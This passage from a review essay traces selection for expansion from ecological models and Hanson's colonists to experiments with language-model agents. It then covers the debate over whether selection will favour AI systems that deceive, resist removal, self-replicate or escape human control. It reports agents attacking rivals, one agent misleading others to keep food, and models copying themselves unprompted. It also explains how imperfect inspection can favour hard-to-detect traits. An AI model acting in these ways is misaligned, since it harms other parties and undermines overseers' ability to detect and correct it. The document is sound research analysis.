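Suppose K is 20 and a crowded patch holds 40 young whose competitive shares average 45%, for a total of 18. A juvenile with a 45% share has a 50% chance of surviving, while one with a 5% share has about a 6% chance. In a new patch with only five young, all survive even if each has a share of just 5%. Competitive ability, which strongly affects survival in a crowded patch, therefore makes almost no difference at the edge.

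The researchers first let each population evolve in a confined area until its traits stopped changing, then released it into the empty strip. They ran 20 simulations for each combination of R and K, with R between 3 and 8 and K between 5 and 60. The averages for each combination fell within these ranges:

| Share of the budget spent on | Confined population | Moving edge |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | 0.1% to 7% | 29% to 48% |
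| Reproduction | 47% to 56% | 48% to 68% |
| Competitive ability | 37% to 51% | 7% at most |

Greater dispersal evolved at the edge under every setting, and the lowest dispersal there was more than four times the highest in a confined population. Selection for spreading into empty space is therefore highly reliable in this model. As in Avida when resources were abundant, selection also favoured faster reproduction, though the increase was smaller. The front sped up at first, then settled at a constant speed once the traits had reached their best balance.

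The changes did not last behind the front. As the patches founded by the most expansionist individuals filled up, dispersal fell and competitive ability rose, until the traits there were almost identical to those of a population that had never expanded.

The result was different when the researchers filled the strip with a second species that competed for the same places. When that species reproduced quickly, the invaders advanced at only an eighth of their speed in empty space. Those at the edge evolved to devote 8% of their resources to dispersal, compared with 42% when the strip was empty, because they needed competitive ability to gain ground. Against species that both competed strongly and reproduced quickly, the invaders often failed to spread. The strong selection for dispersal therefore depended on the space being empty.

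Reproduction increases less consistently than dispersal. Burton and colleagues report that in early work with other forms of the trade-off, dispersal still increased at the expense of competitive ability, but reproduction could rise or fall. In *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, living populations at the edge dispersed more after eight generations but had lower growth rates, possibly because movement used energy that could have gone into offspring.

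### After expansion stops

Whether a fast disperser keeps the space it has claimed depends on how much its speed disadvantages it in crowded conditions. Perkins, Boettiger and Phillips (2016), in *After the games are over*, simulated two types that start in equal numbers at one end of a line, one with a dispersal rate 20% higher than the other's. They followed both until long after the population had filled the line.

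If dispersal had no cost, the faster type kept more than its original share indefinitely. It reached the distant areas first, and once those areas were full, the slower type had no advantage that could reverse those early gains. The faster type's lasting share was larger when the territory was larger or when the difference in dispersal between the two types was greater.

The slower type gained only a little if the faster type's growth rate was 20% lower. Growth rates stop mattering in this model once an area is full, as in Chevin's model of two types with the same carrying capacity. But if the faster type was even 10% worse at competing in a crowd, the slower type eventually replaced it everywhere. Burton and colleagues built such a disadvantage into their model, which explains why their interior populations lost the traits that had evolved at the edge.

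A temporary period of empty space can therefore have a permanent effect, but only if expansionists can still compete once the space fills. The models assume particular disadvantages to expansion, so they cannot show whether the effect usually lasts.

### Hanson's interstellar colonists

The economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to interstellar colonists in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). His colonists land at "oases", such as stars, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards new oases. They choose how long to wait before launching, how fast and how far to send the seeds, and how well to protect them. Faster or tougher seeds take more resources, so a colony can launch fewer of them.

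Hanson assumes that colonists vary in what they value, that each colony acts independently, and that whoever reaches an empty oasis first gets it. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that expansion continues long enough for selection to determine behaviour at the frontier. The colonists there must then be those that sustain the highest average speed, counting both travel and the time spent at each oasis.

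He finds that, at a stable frontier, only one seed from each oasis survives on average to found a new colony. This is because any lineage at the front with surplus survivors could advance faster by leaving each oasis earlier with fewer seeds. For example, if one seed in a hundred survives, a lineage that waits 100 years at each oasis and launches 400 seeds on a 10-light-year journey lasting another century quadruples with each generation and advances 10 light years every 200 years. A second lineage that leaves after 50 years can launch only 100 seeds. One survives, so the lineage does not multiply, but it advances 10 light years every 150 years and leaves the first behind.

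Frontier colonists therefore put nearly everything they produce into seeds that are lost on the way. Each seed can also require enormous resources. If the risk per light year is constant and one seed in a trillion survives the journey, halving that risk raises survival to one in a million. A colony would gain from this protection even if each seed then required up to a million times as many resources.

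This is extreme expansion into empty space, but Hanson's colonists do not hold as much as possible in each place. They ignore resources that yield returns too slowly, which could include much of a star's light and mass. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry after the frontier instead of developing what they have.

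### How far the argument reaches

Hanson's argument is a mathematical derivation, so it doesn't test whether its assumptions would hold. One doubtful assumption is that selection has enough time. Sandberg (2018) points out in *Space races* that short hops between oases give Hanson's colonists many generations in which to evolve. A civilisation could instead launch probes directly at distant galaxies and need only a few generations. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that colonising the reachable universe this way would take only modest energy and resources. Selection also needs heritable differences, and colonists that checked their copied instructions for errors might produce very few.

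Physics limits how much faster extra resources can make a probe. Sandberg considers a civilisation that builds probes from a fraction f of its mass and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. The probes then travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. Using half the mass for energy gives 87% of light speed, while using 90% gives 99.5%, with a fifth as many probes. Collisions with dust may lower the maximum speed, and two competitors that both reach that maximum gain nothing by devoting more resources to speed. Below it, small differences in speed can still decide who arrives first. Over a billion light years, a probe travelling close to light speed arrives about a year earlier if it is one part in a billion faster.

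A lineage could keep up with the frontier without valuing speed for its own sake. It could race as hard as its rivals while new territory remained, then pursue other aims once the frontier had moved on. Selection at the edge would then determine how colonists travel but not what they eventually do with their territory. Hanson's prediction about colonists left behind assumes that they keep the frontier's preferences, which rules this out. In Burton and colleagues' model, however, traits in the interior evolved back.

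Wei Dai, whom Hanson thanks in the paper, suggested that competing regions might concentrate their resources on their borders and leave their interiors relatively untouched. In a mailing-list reply in March 1998, Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, but said someone would have to model it. His paper also allows for later, slower waves of colonists that use what the first wave ignored. Without rivals, a second wave from the same origin at 79% of the first wave's speed would, at any given time, have reached about half the volume the first wave had reached.

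Coordination could remove the reward for speed, for example if colonists agreed in advance who owned which stars. Hanson thought such property rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. He notes that the biological world has little coordination on any scale larger than a tribe.

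## Populations of language-model agents with scarce resources

Hanson's colonists plan their journeys, and selection determines which plans persist at the frontier. Researchers can now build small artificial worlds whose agents also plan, using a language model to select their actions. These agents gather food, send messages, share, steal and sometimes reproduce. In several experiments, they multiplied or attacked without being instructed to.

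Aggression by language-model agents need not have evolved. A language model enters the simulation already trained on a large amount of human writing, so an agent that attacks in its first few moves shows a disposition it acquired in training. An evolved strategy has to spread during the run through inherited differences, as Tierra's parasites did. Most experiments with language models measure dispositions, and only a few include heredity.

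### Eight models on one grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and it dies when its energy runs out. It gains 50 units by stepping onto food and uses 150 to produce an offspring. Agents can also give energy to others nearby, or kill them and take their energy. The prompt contains these rules but no goal. The researchers used eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though not all of them in every experiment.

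When food was plentiful, the population grew exponentially for 200 steps and few agents died. Most agents reproduced soon after they had enough reserves to do so, while a minority first built up much larger reserves. The population did expand into empty space, but the researchers had switched off attacking and sharing, and they ran only GPT-4o-mini because unrestricted growth would have made the other models too expensive. Exponential growth is also weak evidence of any special drive to expand, because it happens whenever agents keep reproducing at a steady rate and rarely die.

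With attacking and sharing restored and the population capped at 60, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. GPT-4.1-mini agents shared little and kept trying to reproduce, but once they had ample energy and the population had reached its cap, they settled in the food-rich areas. GPT-4o agents kept exploring under the same conditions.

The most widely quoted result comes from a harsher test. The researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They repeated the test after adding one sentence to the prompt, which told the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared:

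| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, standard prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

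Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but it was probably six per setting, because every percentage is a multiple of one sixth and the averages and spreads they report for sharing also fit that number. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials under the standard prompt and in one of six under the other. If the added sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 8% of the time. Neither Claude model attacked in any of its 12 trials, but a model with a 20% chance of attacking in each trial would also go 12 trials without attacking about 7% of the time. Some of the differences between models are so large that the differences are probably real, but with so few trials the percentages are only rough estimates.

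Model size alone does not predict aggression. The researchers also write that only larger models showed aggression, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are both larger than the "mini" models, never attacked in this test.

### Is "survival instinct" the right name?

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have "genuine survival instincts", which they attribute to the survival reasoning found throughout human writing. The agents' explanations fit this account. For example, one agent wrote that taking its neighbour's energy "may be the only way to survive", and apologised before attacking.

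The main reason for doubt is that the prompt tells each agent it can reproduce and can "attack and kill" others to get their energy, and the reply form includes a line for naming a victim at every step. An agent that fills in the line may only be using an option it was given. The researchers saw similar behaviour with milder wording, such as "attack" alone, so the word "kill" was not responsible. But they did not measure how often a model would pick any option given the same prominence. In the Avida experiments on altruism, Clune and colleagues compared donations with an instruction that did nothing, and a similar dummy option would help here.

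The effect of the "game" sentence is hard to interpret. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less because it no longer treated the threat as real. But since one sentence could remove most of the attacks, the model may instead have been matching its behaviour to the kind of story the prompt implied. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often under both prompts, so neither explanation covers every model.

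A further experiment counts against a single drive to survive. The researchers told agents to fetch treasure that lay beyond a poison zone and warned them that entering it would soon kill them. GPT-4o obeyed in a third of trials, compared with all trials when the path was safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked in half of its trials, entered the poison zone every time, as did GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that refused may also have predicted that they would die before reaching the treasure, which would make turning back sensible even if completing the task were their only goal.

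It is safer to call the tendency to attack a disposition than an evolved strategy. It matters whatever its origin, but it could not have evolved in these runs, because each offspring ran on the same model as its parent, under the same rules, and the researchers did not put different models in competition within one population. If GPT-4o and Claude agents had competed for the same food, the choice of model would have been a heritable difference, and the researchers could have seen whether attackers or sharers left more descendants.

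### Attacks under other rules

All eight models date from 2024 or 2025 and are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Later studies have not repeated the two-agent test with current models, but they show how much the surrounding rules matter.

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a 9-by-9 grid where they could gather, trade, rest, train and fight. The agents attacked one another often, with 76 and 85 attacks in two 60-turn games with the lowest food requirement. The two Claude models in the earlier test were peaceful, but this result shows that not every Claude model is peaceful in every setting. One difference is that an attack in this arena causes damage instead of killing outright, which may make agents more willing to attack.

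Raising the amount of food that agents needed each turn from 2 units to 7 cut the number of attacks to 19, but agents also died much sooner, so there were fewer actions of any kind. Attacks made up about 12% of all actions in the first of the easy games and 9% in the hardest, so scarcity hardly changed how readily agents fought. Trades peaked at 29 when agents needed 5 units, compared with 11 or 12 in the easiest games and 8 in the hardest.

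Pasichnyk also ran one game in which agents could reproduce. Half of them could propose to mate and the other half decided whether to accept. Offspring inherited a mutated average of their parents' attributes, such as strength and speed. No agent attacked another in 40 turns. Pasichnyk concludes that competition for mates removes aggression. Food requirements cannot explain the contrast with the survival games, because they were equally low in the easiest of those games. But the grid size and the option to send messages, among other things, had also changed. The result is worth following up, but a single game with only three births is not a test of selection.

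In *The Energy Society* (2026), every piece of text an agent generates uses up part of a limited budget, and the agent stops operating when the budget runs out. Larger models consistently spent more than they earned, even when the researchers charged all models the same rate per unit of text, and smaller models were unexpectedly resilient. In Tierra, a long genome is a handicap when every program gets the same processor time. A more capable model may face a similar handicap when its reasoning uses up the budget it needs to survive.

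### Agents with inherited personalities

*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to the conditions for natural selection. Each run begins with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, all using the same modest open model, a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The agents live for at most 100 steps, need food, and can give energy to a neighbour or steal it from one. An agent can also use energy to produce an offspring, which inherits personality scores between −1 and 1 for traits such as agreeableness, dominance and honesty. These scores appear in the agent's prompt, and each has a 50% chance of changing slightly at birth. No formula rewards any personality, so a trait can spread only if its carriers leave more offspring.

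Aggression stayed rare in every version of this world. Another language model labelled the agents' actions from the logs, and altruistic acts often outnumbered purely individualistic ones. Agents did sometimes exploit others. One left a note warning that food was scarce in the south, and its private reasoning shows that the purpose was to keep the area for itself. The researchers think antagonism was rare mainly because developers train language models to be cooperative. Theft also stayed limited among the evolved programs in the Z80 soup, even though those programs had no such training.

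Many populations failed to persist, let alone expand. The researchers ran each version five times, for up to 3,000 steps. With scarce food, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average. When agents could also remember the last 20 steps instead of one, the average fell to 755. With both the longer memory and abundant food, it fell to 419. The researchers suspect that the extra text in the prompt made agents worse at looking after themselves. Populations of agents encouraged to be creative lasted only 108 steps on average, barely more than one lifetime, so the founders are unlikely to have replaced themselves. GPT-4o-mini agents had multiplied rapidly when food was plentiful, which suggests that growth depends heavily on the model and what its prompt emphasizes.

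The model's training could keep aggression low whatever scores an agent inherited, so low aggression does not show that selection favoured peaceful personalities. A better test would compare the founders' scores with those of agents born much later, and repeat the comparison in a control where the scores had no effect on behaviour. Selection would also have to be strong enough to overcome a high mutation rate. Mutation adds a variance of 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045 to a score at each birth, while the founders' scores, spread evenly from −1 to 1, have a variance of about 0.33. Ignoring the effect of the limits at −1 and 1, mutation adds about as much variation in seven or eight generations as the founders had among them. An average run with scarce food lasted at least 16 generations, so the last agents' scores may have had little in common with those of their founding ancestors.

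### When selfish agents die out

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) made inherited differences much larger and removed mutation. Their agents are hunter-gatherers, and the prompt assigns each one a moral type. Universal agents care about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who return the favour, kin-focused agents about their family, and selfish agents only about themselves. Offspring always inherit their parent's type. Every run began with two agents of each type and lasted up to 80 steps, and the researchers recorded which types still had living members at the end. They used GPT-5-mini, which is newer than any model on Masumori and Ikegami's grid.

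| Setting | Runs | Universal survived | Reciprocal survived | Kin-focused survived | Selfish survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents survived in 4 of the 20 runs and universal agents in 12. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of help from others and partly to fighting, since selfish agents short of food sometimes attacked one another as rivals. On average, between one and two types remained per run, so some runs ended with one type taking over and others with several types still present. Eighty steps are too few to show whether those types would have kept coexisting.

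The rules put selfish agents at a disadvantage because newborns have so little health that they usually need food from a parent, and the researchers defined selfish agents as ones that reproduce but do not care for their young. The poor results of selfish agents are therefore little evidence on whether taking from others is a successful strategy. A lineage that robbed strangers but fed its own young might do much better.

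Kin-focused agents come closest to that. When food was plentiful, they survived most often, in six of eight runs, by benefiting from the universal agents' generosity and putting their own surplus into more children. This strategy is expansionist, since a family grows partly on what others provide. Kin-focused agents also won most often when the researchers repeated this setting with two other models, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The strategy failed in all eight runs with scarce food or less communication. The researchers report that kin-focused agents short of food attacked selfish agents pre-emptively, and that those with less time to communicate often avoided group hunts because nobody had clearly signalled that they wanted to team up.

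This is selection on heritable differences, but among types that the experimenters wrote. The experimenters also prompted every agent to value survival and reproduction, so the wish to multiply did not have to evolve. With only two founders of each type, a couple of early accidents could remove a type that would otherwise have done well.

### Strategies that spread without offspring

A strategy can also spread because others copy it. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents share a stock of fish that regrows between rounds. A group can take at most rK/4 each round without running the stock down, where K is the largest stock the lake can hold and r is the stock's growth rate. This is 5% of K in the harsh setting (r = 0.2) and 15% in the rich one (r = 0.6). Each agent must also eat a fixed amount per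 round. The agents do not know the formula, but they see how their peers have fared, can punish one another, and vote on a rule for the group.

The researchers started some societies with altruistic attitudes, such as preserving the lake for later generations, and others with selfish ones, such as catching as much as possible. Each run lasted up to 50 rounds but ended early if the fish stock collapsed or an agent starved. In the harsh setting, where the stock was easy to exhaust, altruistic societies of larger models lasted longer than selfish ones, while smaller models soon overfished regardless of their starting attitude. In the rich setting, selfish societies of smaller models often lasted longer than altruistic ones, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little to feed themselves.

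The choice of model affected how long societies lasted more than the starting attitude did. In the rich setting, the model accounted for about 28% of the variation and the starting attitude for about 2%. DeepSeek-R1 societies often reached the 50-round limit by cautiously adjusting their catch, while those of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly ended around round 30.

Copying successful peers did not reliably produce restraint. Societies whose agents could learn from one another but had no group rule lasted 17.6 rounds on average, hardly longer than the 16.2 rounds they lasted with neither. With a group rule but no peer learning, they lasted 27.1 rounds, or 38.2 if the agents started out selfish. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents imitate whoever is doing well at the moment, which in a fishery is often whoever is overfishing. The result is a tragedy of the commons, with imitation in place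 of reproduction. But the agents read about their peers' results and decide for themselves what to do, so their attitudes change less than they would if they copied strategies exactly.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, calculated which kind of agent would win in the long run. Their agents, all running the model Kimi-K2, play by writing short programs that can read the opponent's code. Some had instructions simply to maximise their score. Others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group could use deception. The researchers measured the average score of each kind against every other and put the results into the replicator equation:

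growth rate of a type's share = its average score − the population's average score.

In the Coin Game, where a player gains one point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two when the opponent takes one, plain score maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either cooperators or deceivers took over, depending on the starting mixture, because selection favoured whichever of the two was already common.

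Cooperators can persist because constant defection against an opponent that retaliates earns less than mutual cooperation. Over ten rounds, two programs that always cooperate earn 30 points each. A program that always defects against one that copies its opponent's last move earns only 14, with 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. The protection is imperfect, because a program that defects only in the last round would earn 32. Programs that read each other's code could in principle detect this plan and respond. Cooperation is harder to enforce in the Coin Game, since a program has to track positions on a grid as well as the opponent's past behaviour, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner think cooperative strategies are harder to write for it.

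No agents reproduced in this study, and the equation cannot introduce new types of agent. It also treats the measured scores as exact, although they come from ten runs per pairing. Still, the same model with the same three sets of instructions gave a takeover by self-interested agents in one game and two possible outcomes in the other, so the type of agent that selection favoured depended on the rules of the game.

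### Spore.fun in plan and in practice

Spore.fun, launched in December 2024, ran this kind of experiment outside the laboratory. Phala, the company whose servers host the agents, presents it as AI that evolves without human intervention. Each agent was to issue its own meme coin, a cryptocurrency with no purpose beyond speculation, promote it on the social network X, and pay for its computing from the proceeds. An agent whose coin reached a total market value of $500,000 would create offspring with a mutated copy of its settings, and one that failed within a set time, such as 14 days, would delete itself. The agents ran inside secure hardware that hides a program and its passwords even from the machine's owner.

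Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed the project for four months and interviewed its developers. As designed, agents issued coins, posted constantly and reproduced when they reached the threshold. The original agent had two offspring, named Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one. By 18 May 2025, only the original was still alive, with a coin worth $1.1 million in total and about $114,000 in its wallet.

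The family therefore grew for three generations, shrank for two and left no surviving descendants. Any mutations disappeared with it, so the experiment gives no example of a strategy that selection preserved. Adam and Eve were genetically identical, according to Hu and Rong, and came to behave differently because they had stored different conversations on X. Adam rejected human involvement in the design of its offspring, while Eve welcomed it. One of the developers, Marvin Tong, then drew up separate rules for the two lines. Adam's descendants would launch coins quickly and without protection, accepting that most would fail, while Eve's would limit individual contributions and set money aside. Neither line lasted long enough for fast expansion to compete with restraint.

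The developers did much of the adapting. Traders known as snipers, many of them bots, watched the agents' public wallets and bought up each new coin as soon as it appeared, which ruined the first launches. The developers responded by spreading the money over seven possible launches, and later by having agents abandon any launch that looked suspicious. Hu and Rong compare this to the arms races in Tierra, but there the defences evolved instead of being added by developers.

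The fitness rule also depended largely on people. Its designers chose the $500,000 threshold, and whether an agent reached it depended on the mood of speculators. One developer recalled a market so "hot" that people put money into Adam's and Eve's coins almost at once, before either agent had done much to earn it. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes the exposure to markets and online attention as a move from closed simulation towards something more open-ended. That exposure also made success very noisy, and in a family of 14 agents noise can easily hide any effect of inherited settings.

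Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that AI systems could soon fund and extend their own operation without human involvement. Spore.fun's agents earned money and created offspring, but people could still stop them. X limits how much an account can post and can suspend accounts it considers manipulative, and the developers kept a switch that could shut down any agent.

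## Whether these results apply to selection among AI systems

Commercial AI systems depend on people's money, as Spore.fun's agents do, and people decide whether to copy them. Researchers disagree about whether this dependence will stop selection from favouring systems that seize resources.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gave an influential early argument that it will not. The argument has three premises:

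1. AI systems vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread further than others.
2. Selection therefore favours versions that gain more resources and more copies.
3. Those versions compete with people.

### From copying to competition with people

The first premise applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI systems. Developers adapt AI systems to different users, so the systems vary. They also reuse designs, data and training methods, so a new model resembles earlier ones even if its developers train it from scratch. Customers adopt some systems more than others, and rivals imitate the popular ones. Hendrycks compares this to the history of web browsers, in which Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

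It is easy to accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but this predicts little by itself. Hendrycks points out that scientific theories, musical genres and car designs also meet them. Avida's organisms meet them too, yet often settle into stable coexistence, and simulated predators that meet them can evolve restraint.

The case for the second premise rests on examples of traits that would help a system spread. Suppose a company runs two AI systems, one it can easily switch off and another its daily operations depend on. The second is more likely to be running a year later, whether or not anyone designed it to resist removal. Similarly, a system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. Hendrycks expects companies to adopt whichever systems work best and to supervise them less and less, for fear of losing to rivals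 that do both.

Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning only that they help a system's information spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system has selfish motives. An AI that does a job exactly as its owner wishes can count as selfish because it leaves a worker unemployed. This broad definition makes it easier to show that selection favours selfishness, but harder to conclude that selfish systems will grab resources. Hendrycks concedes in an appendix that hoarding power can make an agent less successful, since it may do better by spending its resources on offspring. Tierra's programs likewise became smaller as they evolved to copy themselves faster.

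As for the third premise, HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* states that AI systems and people draw on common resources, so an efficient self-replicator would eventually divert some that people need to survive. Hendrycks adds that AIs would have a large advantage in speed. If a computer thinks a million times faster than a person, it has the equivalent of 11 days to consider each second of a conversation. But for now AI systems also depend on people to build and power their hardware, though Hendrycks expects that dependence to end eventually.

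### Breeders and ecosystems

The argument took its current form in *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 *PNAS* paper by virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, AI researcher Luc Steels and theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry. The paper uses "evolvable AI" for AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution, and describes two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

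Müller and colleagues write that selfish replication in an ecosystem "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in very simple systems. Parasites appear regularly in Tierra and Stringmol, where the rules allow one replicator to use another's copying machinery. How far exploitation spreads is much less predictable. Energy theft usually stayed limited in the Z80 soups, and one of Tierra's parasites seems to have helped more types of host persist.

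Müller and colleagues think some AI research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario, though they do not claim that AI has already reached it. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result. The modified agents can also become better at modifying agents. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce. This is imposed fitness, so the system is closer to a breeding programme than to Tierra.

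Müller and colleagues consider breeding risky too. Farmers selected animals for traits such as milk and fur, which have little effect on whether people can control the animals' reproduction. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape their control. A replicator can also manipulate its host without much intelligence, as the rabies virus does.

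### Selection by people

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover every kind of selection, including a breeder's. The evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes mainly from blind selection, in which variants spread by their own success. Under domestication, people decide which variants reproduce. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do, but many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

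Hendrycks had anticipated this distinction and thought it unhelpful. He argued that a company that will lose its customers unless it chooses the most competitive system has little real choice, so its decisions amount to natural selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition rewards whatever customers and regulators demand, which can include safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

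The comparison with airlines works best when the customer bears the risk. Passengers have a strong reason to avoid an airline that crashes, but a company that uses AI to mislead the public may profit from the harm. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor can, and that engineers understand less well how it works. They do not think this makes selection blind, because breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about genes. However, new potato varieties bred without that knowledge sometimes turned out to be poisonous.

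Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. They claim that human aims determine which traits spread, and that those aims may be harmful. An army could breed AI systems to kill, just as some people bred dogs to fight.

In a condensed version of the reply to Müller and colleagues, published in *PNAS* in July 2026, Boudry rejects the idea that selection for intelligence must weaken human control. Decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster without making them harder to control, which shows that greater ability in one domain does not automatically bring a desire to dominate. The example is weak evidence about agents that can send messages, spend money and write software, because a chess program can only choose moves.

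### When people reward harmful traits

Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public. Even if its developer selected for docility, a social media platform might select versions that keep people scrolling, and criminals might select versions good at attacking computers.

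Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers with different preferences produced medieval crop varieties, and such varied preferences make it less likely that every lineage will evolve towards the same selfish type. Boudry accepts that people may breed harmful AI systems, much as tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes, but attributes the harm to the companies' pursuit of profit. This distinction affects the remedy, because laws and liability can change what a company selects for, whereas no company's incentives determine the spread of a system that copies itself.

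People can also select for traits without noticing. Hendrycks points out that developers reward answers that people believe to be true, which can favour a model that tells people what they want to hear. Such a model can spread by seeming useful. In a simpler case in Tierra, an organism got extra processor time by claiming memory it left empty.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that as AI systems grow more complex, evaluators will have to judge them by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. The effect of imperfect inspection can be estimated with a version of the takeover sum. Suppose a hidden trait makes an AI system spread 5% faster per generation, and inspectors find and withdraw a fraction d of the copies that carry it. In each generation, the number of carriers relative to other systems is multiplied by

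1.05 × (1 − d).

The trait declines if inspectors catch more than about 4.8% of carriers per generation, so imperfect inspection can stop a trait with a small advantage. But suppose the trait comes in two forms, and inspectors catch 10% of the carriers of one and 2% of the carriers of the other. The first form shrinks by 5.5% per generation and the second grows by 2.9%, so inspection favours the form that is harder to detect. Müller and colleagues make the same point with antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria unless they kill all the bacteria.

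Boudry thinks deception currently makes an AI system less successful, because developers retrain models that show it. Boudry also cites the argument that competition has led companies to build models that score better on alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what people want. But higher scores are weak evidence against hidden deception, because models could score higher either by being safer or by getting better at passing the tests.

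In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that a deployed model gains no copies by deceiving a user, so no feedback connects deception to reproduction. This is plausible for a single conversation, but across a series of releases developers may keep whatever made a model popular, including flattery they failed to recognise. Measuring whether deceptive versions have left more descendants than honest ones would help to settle the question, but neither Boudry nor the reply provides such a measurement.

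### When domestication lapses

Domesticated animals become feral when they escape and regain control of their own reproduction. Both sides agree that AI systems could do the same and that this would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich expect that AIs competing for survival and resources over many generations would evolve to preserve themselves and might seek dominance. Boudry thinks someone will probably release self-replicating AI eventually, by accident or on purpose. Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions. This makes an ecosystem possible, though it is not yet evolution.

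Boudry expects an arms race between feral AIs and their human and AI opponents, without a permanent winner. Boudry describes computer viruses and worms as a natural experiment that has run since the 1980s without bringing down the internet. But Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses copy themselves without mutation, so selection has little variation to act on. People write most of the improvements. The record of computer viruses is therefore better evidence of how well people can contain self-copying software than of how such software would evolve.

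Feral AIs would start with traits that people had selected. A commenter on Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs still behave more like pets than like wolves. Feral descendants of TerraLingua's mostly peaceful language-model agents might likewise start with little aggression. Their low aggression would protect people only while aggression brought no reproductive advantage or the trait was hard to change.

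Müller and colleagues propose controls on replication and want regulators to treat variants of a model as genetic material. They also want to change selection pressures so that deception and escape from control become disadvantages. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their top priority is for people to keep complete, centralised control over how AI systems reproduce. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but objects to the precautionary principle that Müller and colleagues invoke, because forgoing a beneficial technology also causes harm.

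Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest how regulators could identify systems that need such controls. They would check for five properties:

- The system can create new instances of itself.
- Changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist.
- It has some means of producing variation, such as rewriting or merging its parts.
- Benchmarks, user engagement, survival or some other pressure selects among the variants.
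- It can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or cloud servers.

Developers of high-impact systems would keep records of each system's ancestry and could not release one that acquires cloud computing or deploys itself without supervision. Blocking only some of these properties may not be enough. After Ray turned mutation off in Tierra, no new kinds of organism could arise, but one size of organism could still eliminate another.

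### What counts as the replicator

A Tierra organism is a single program that acts, competes and copies itself. In AI, different things do each of these, and there are at least four candidates for the replicator:

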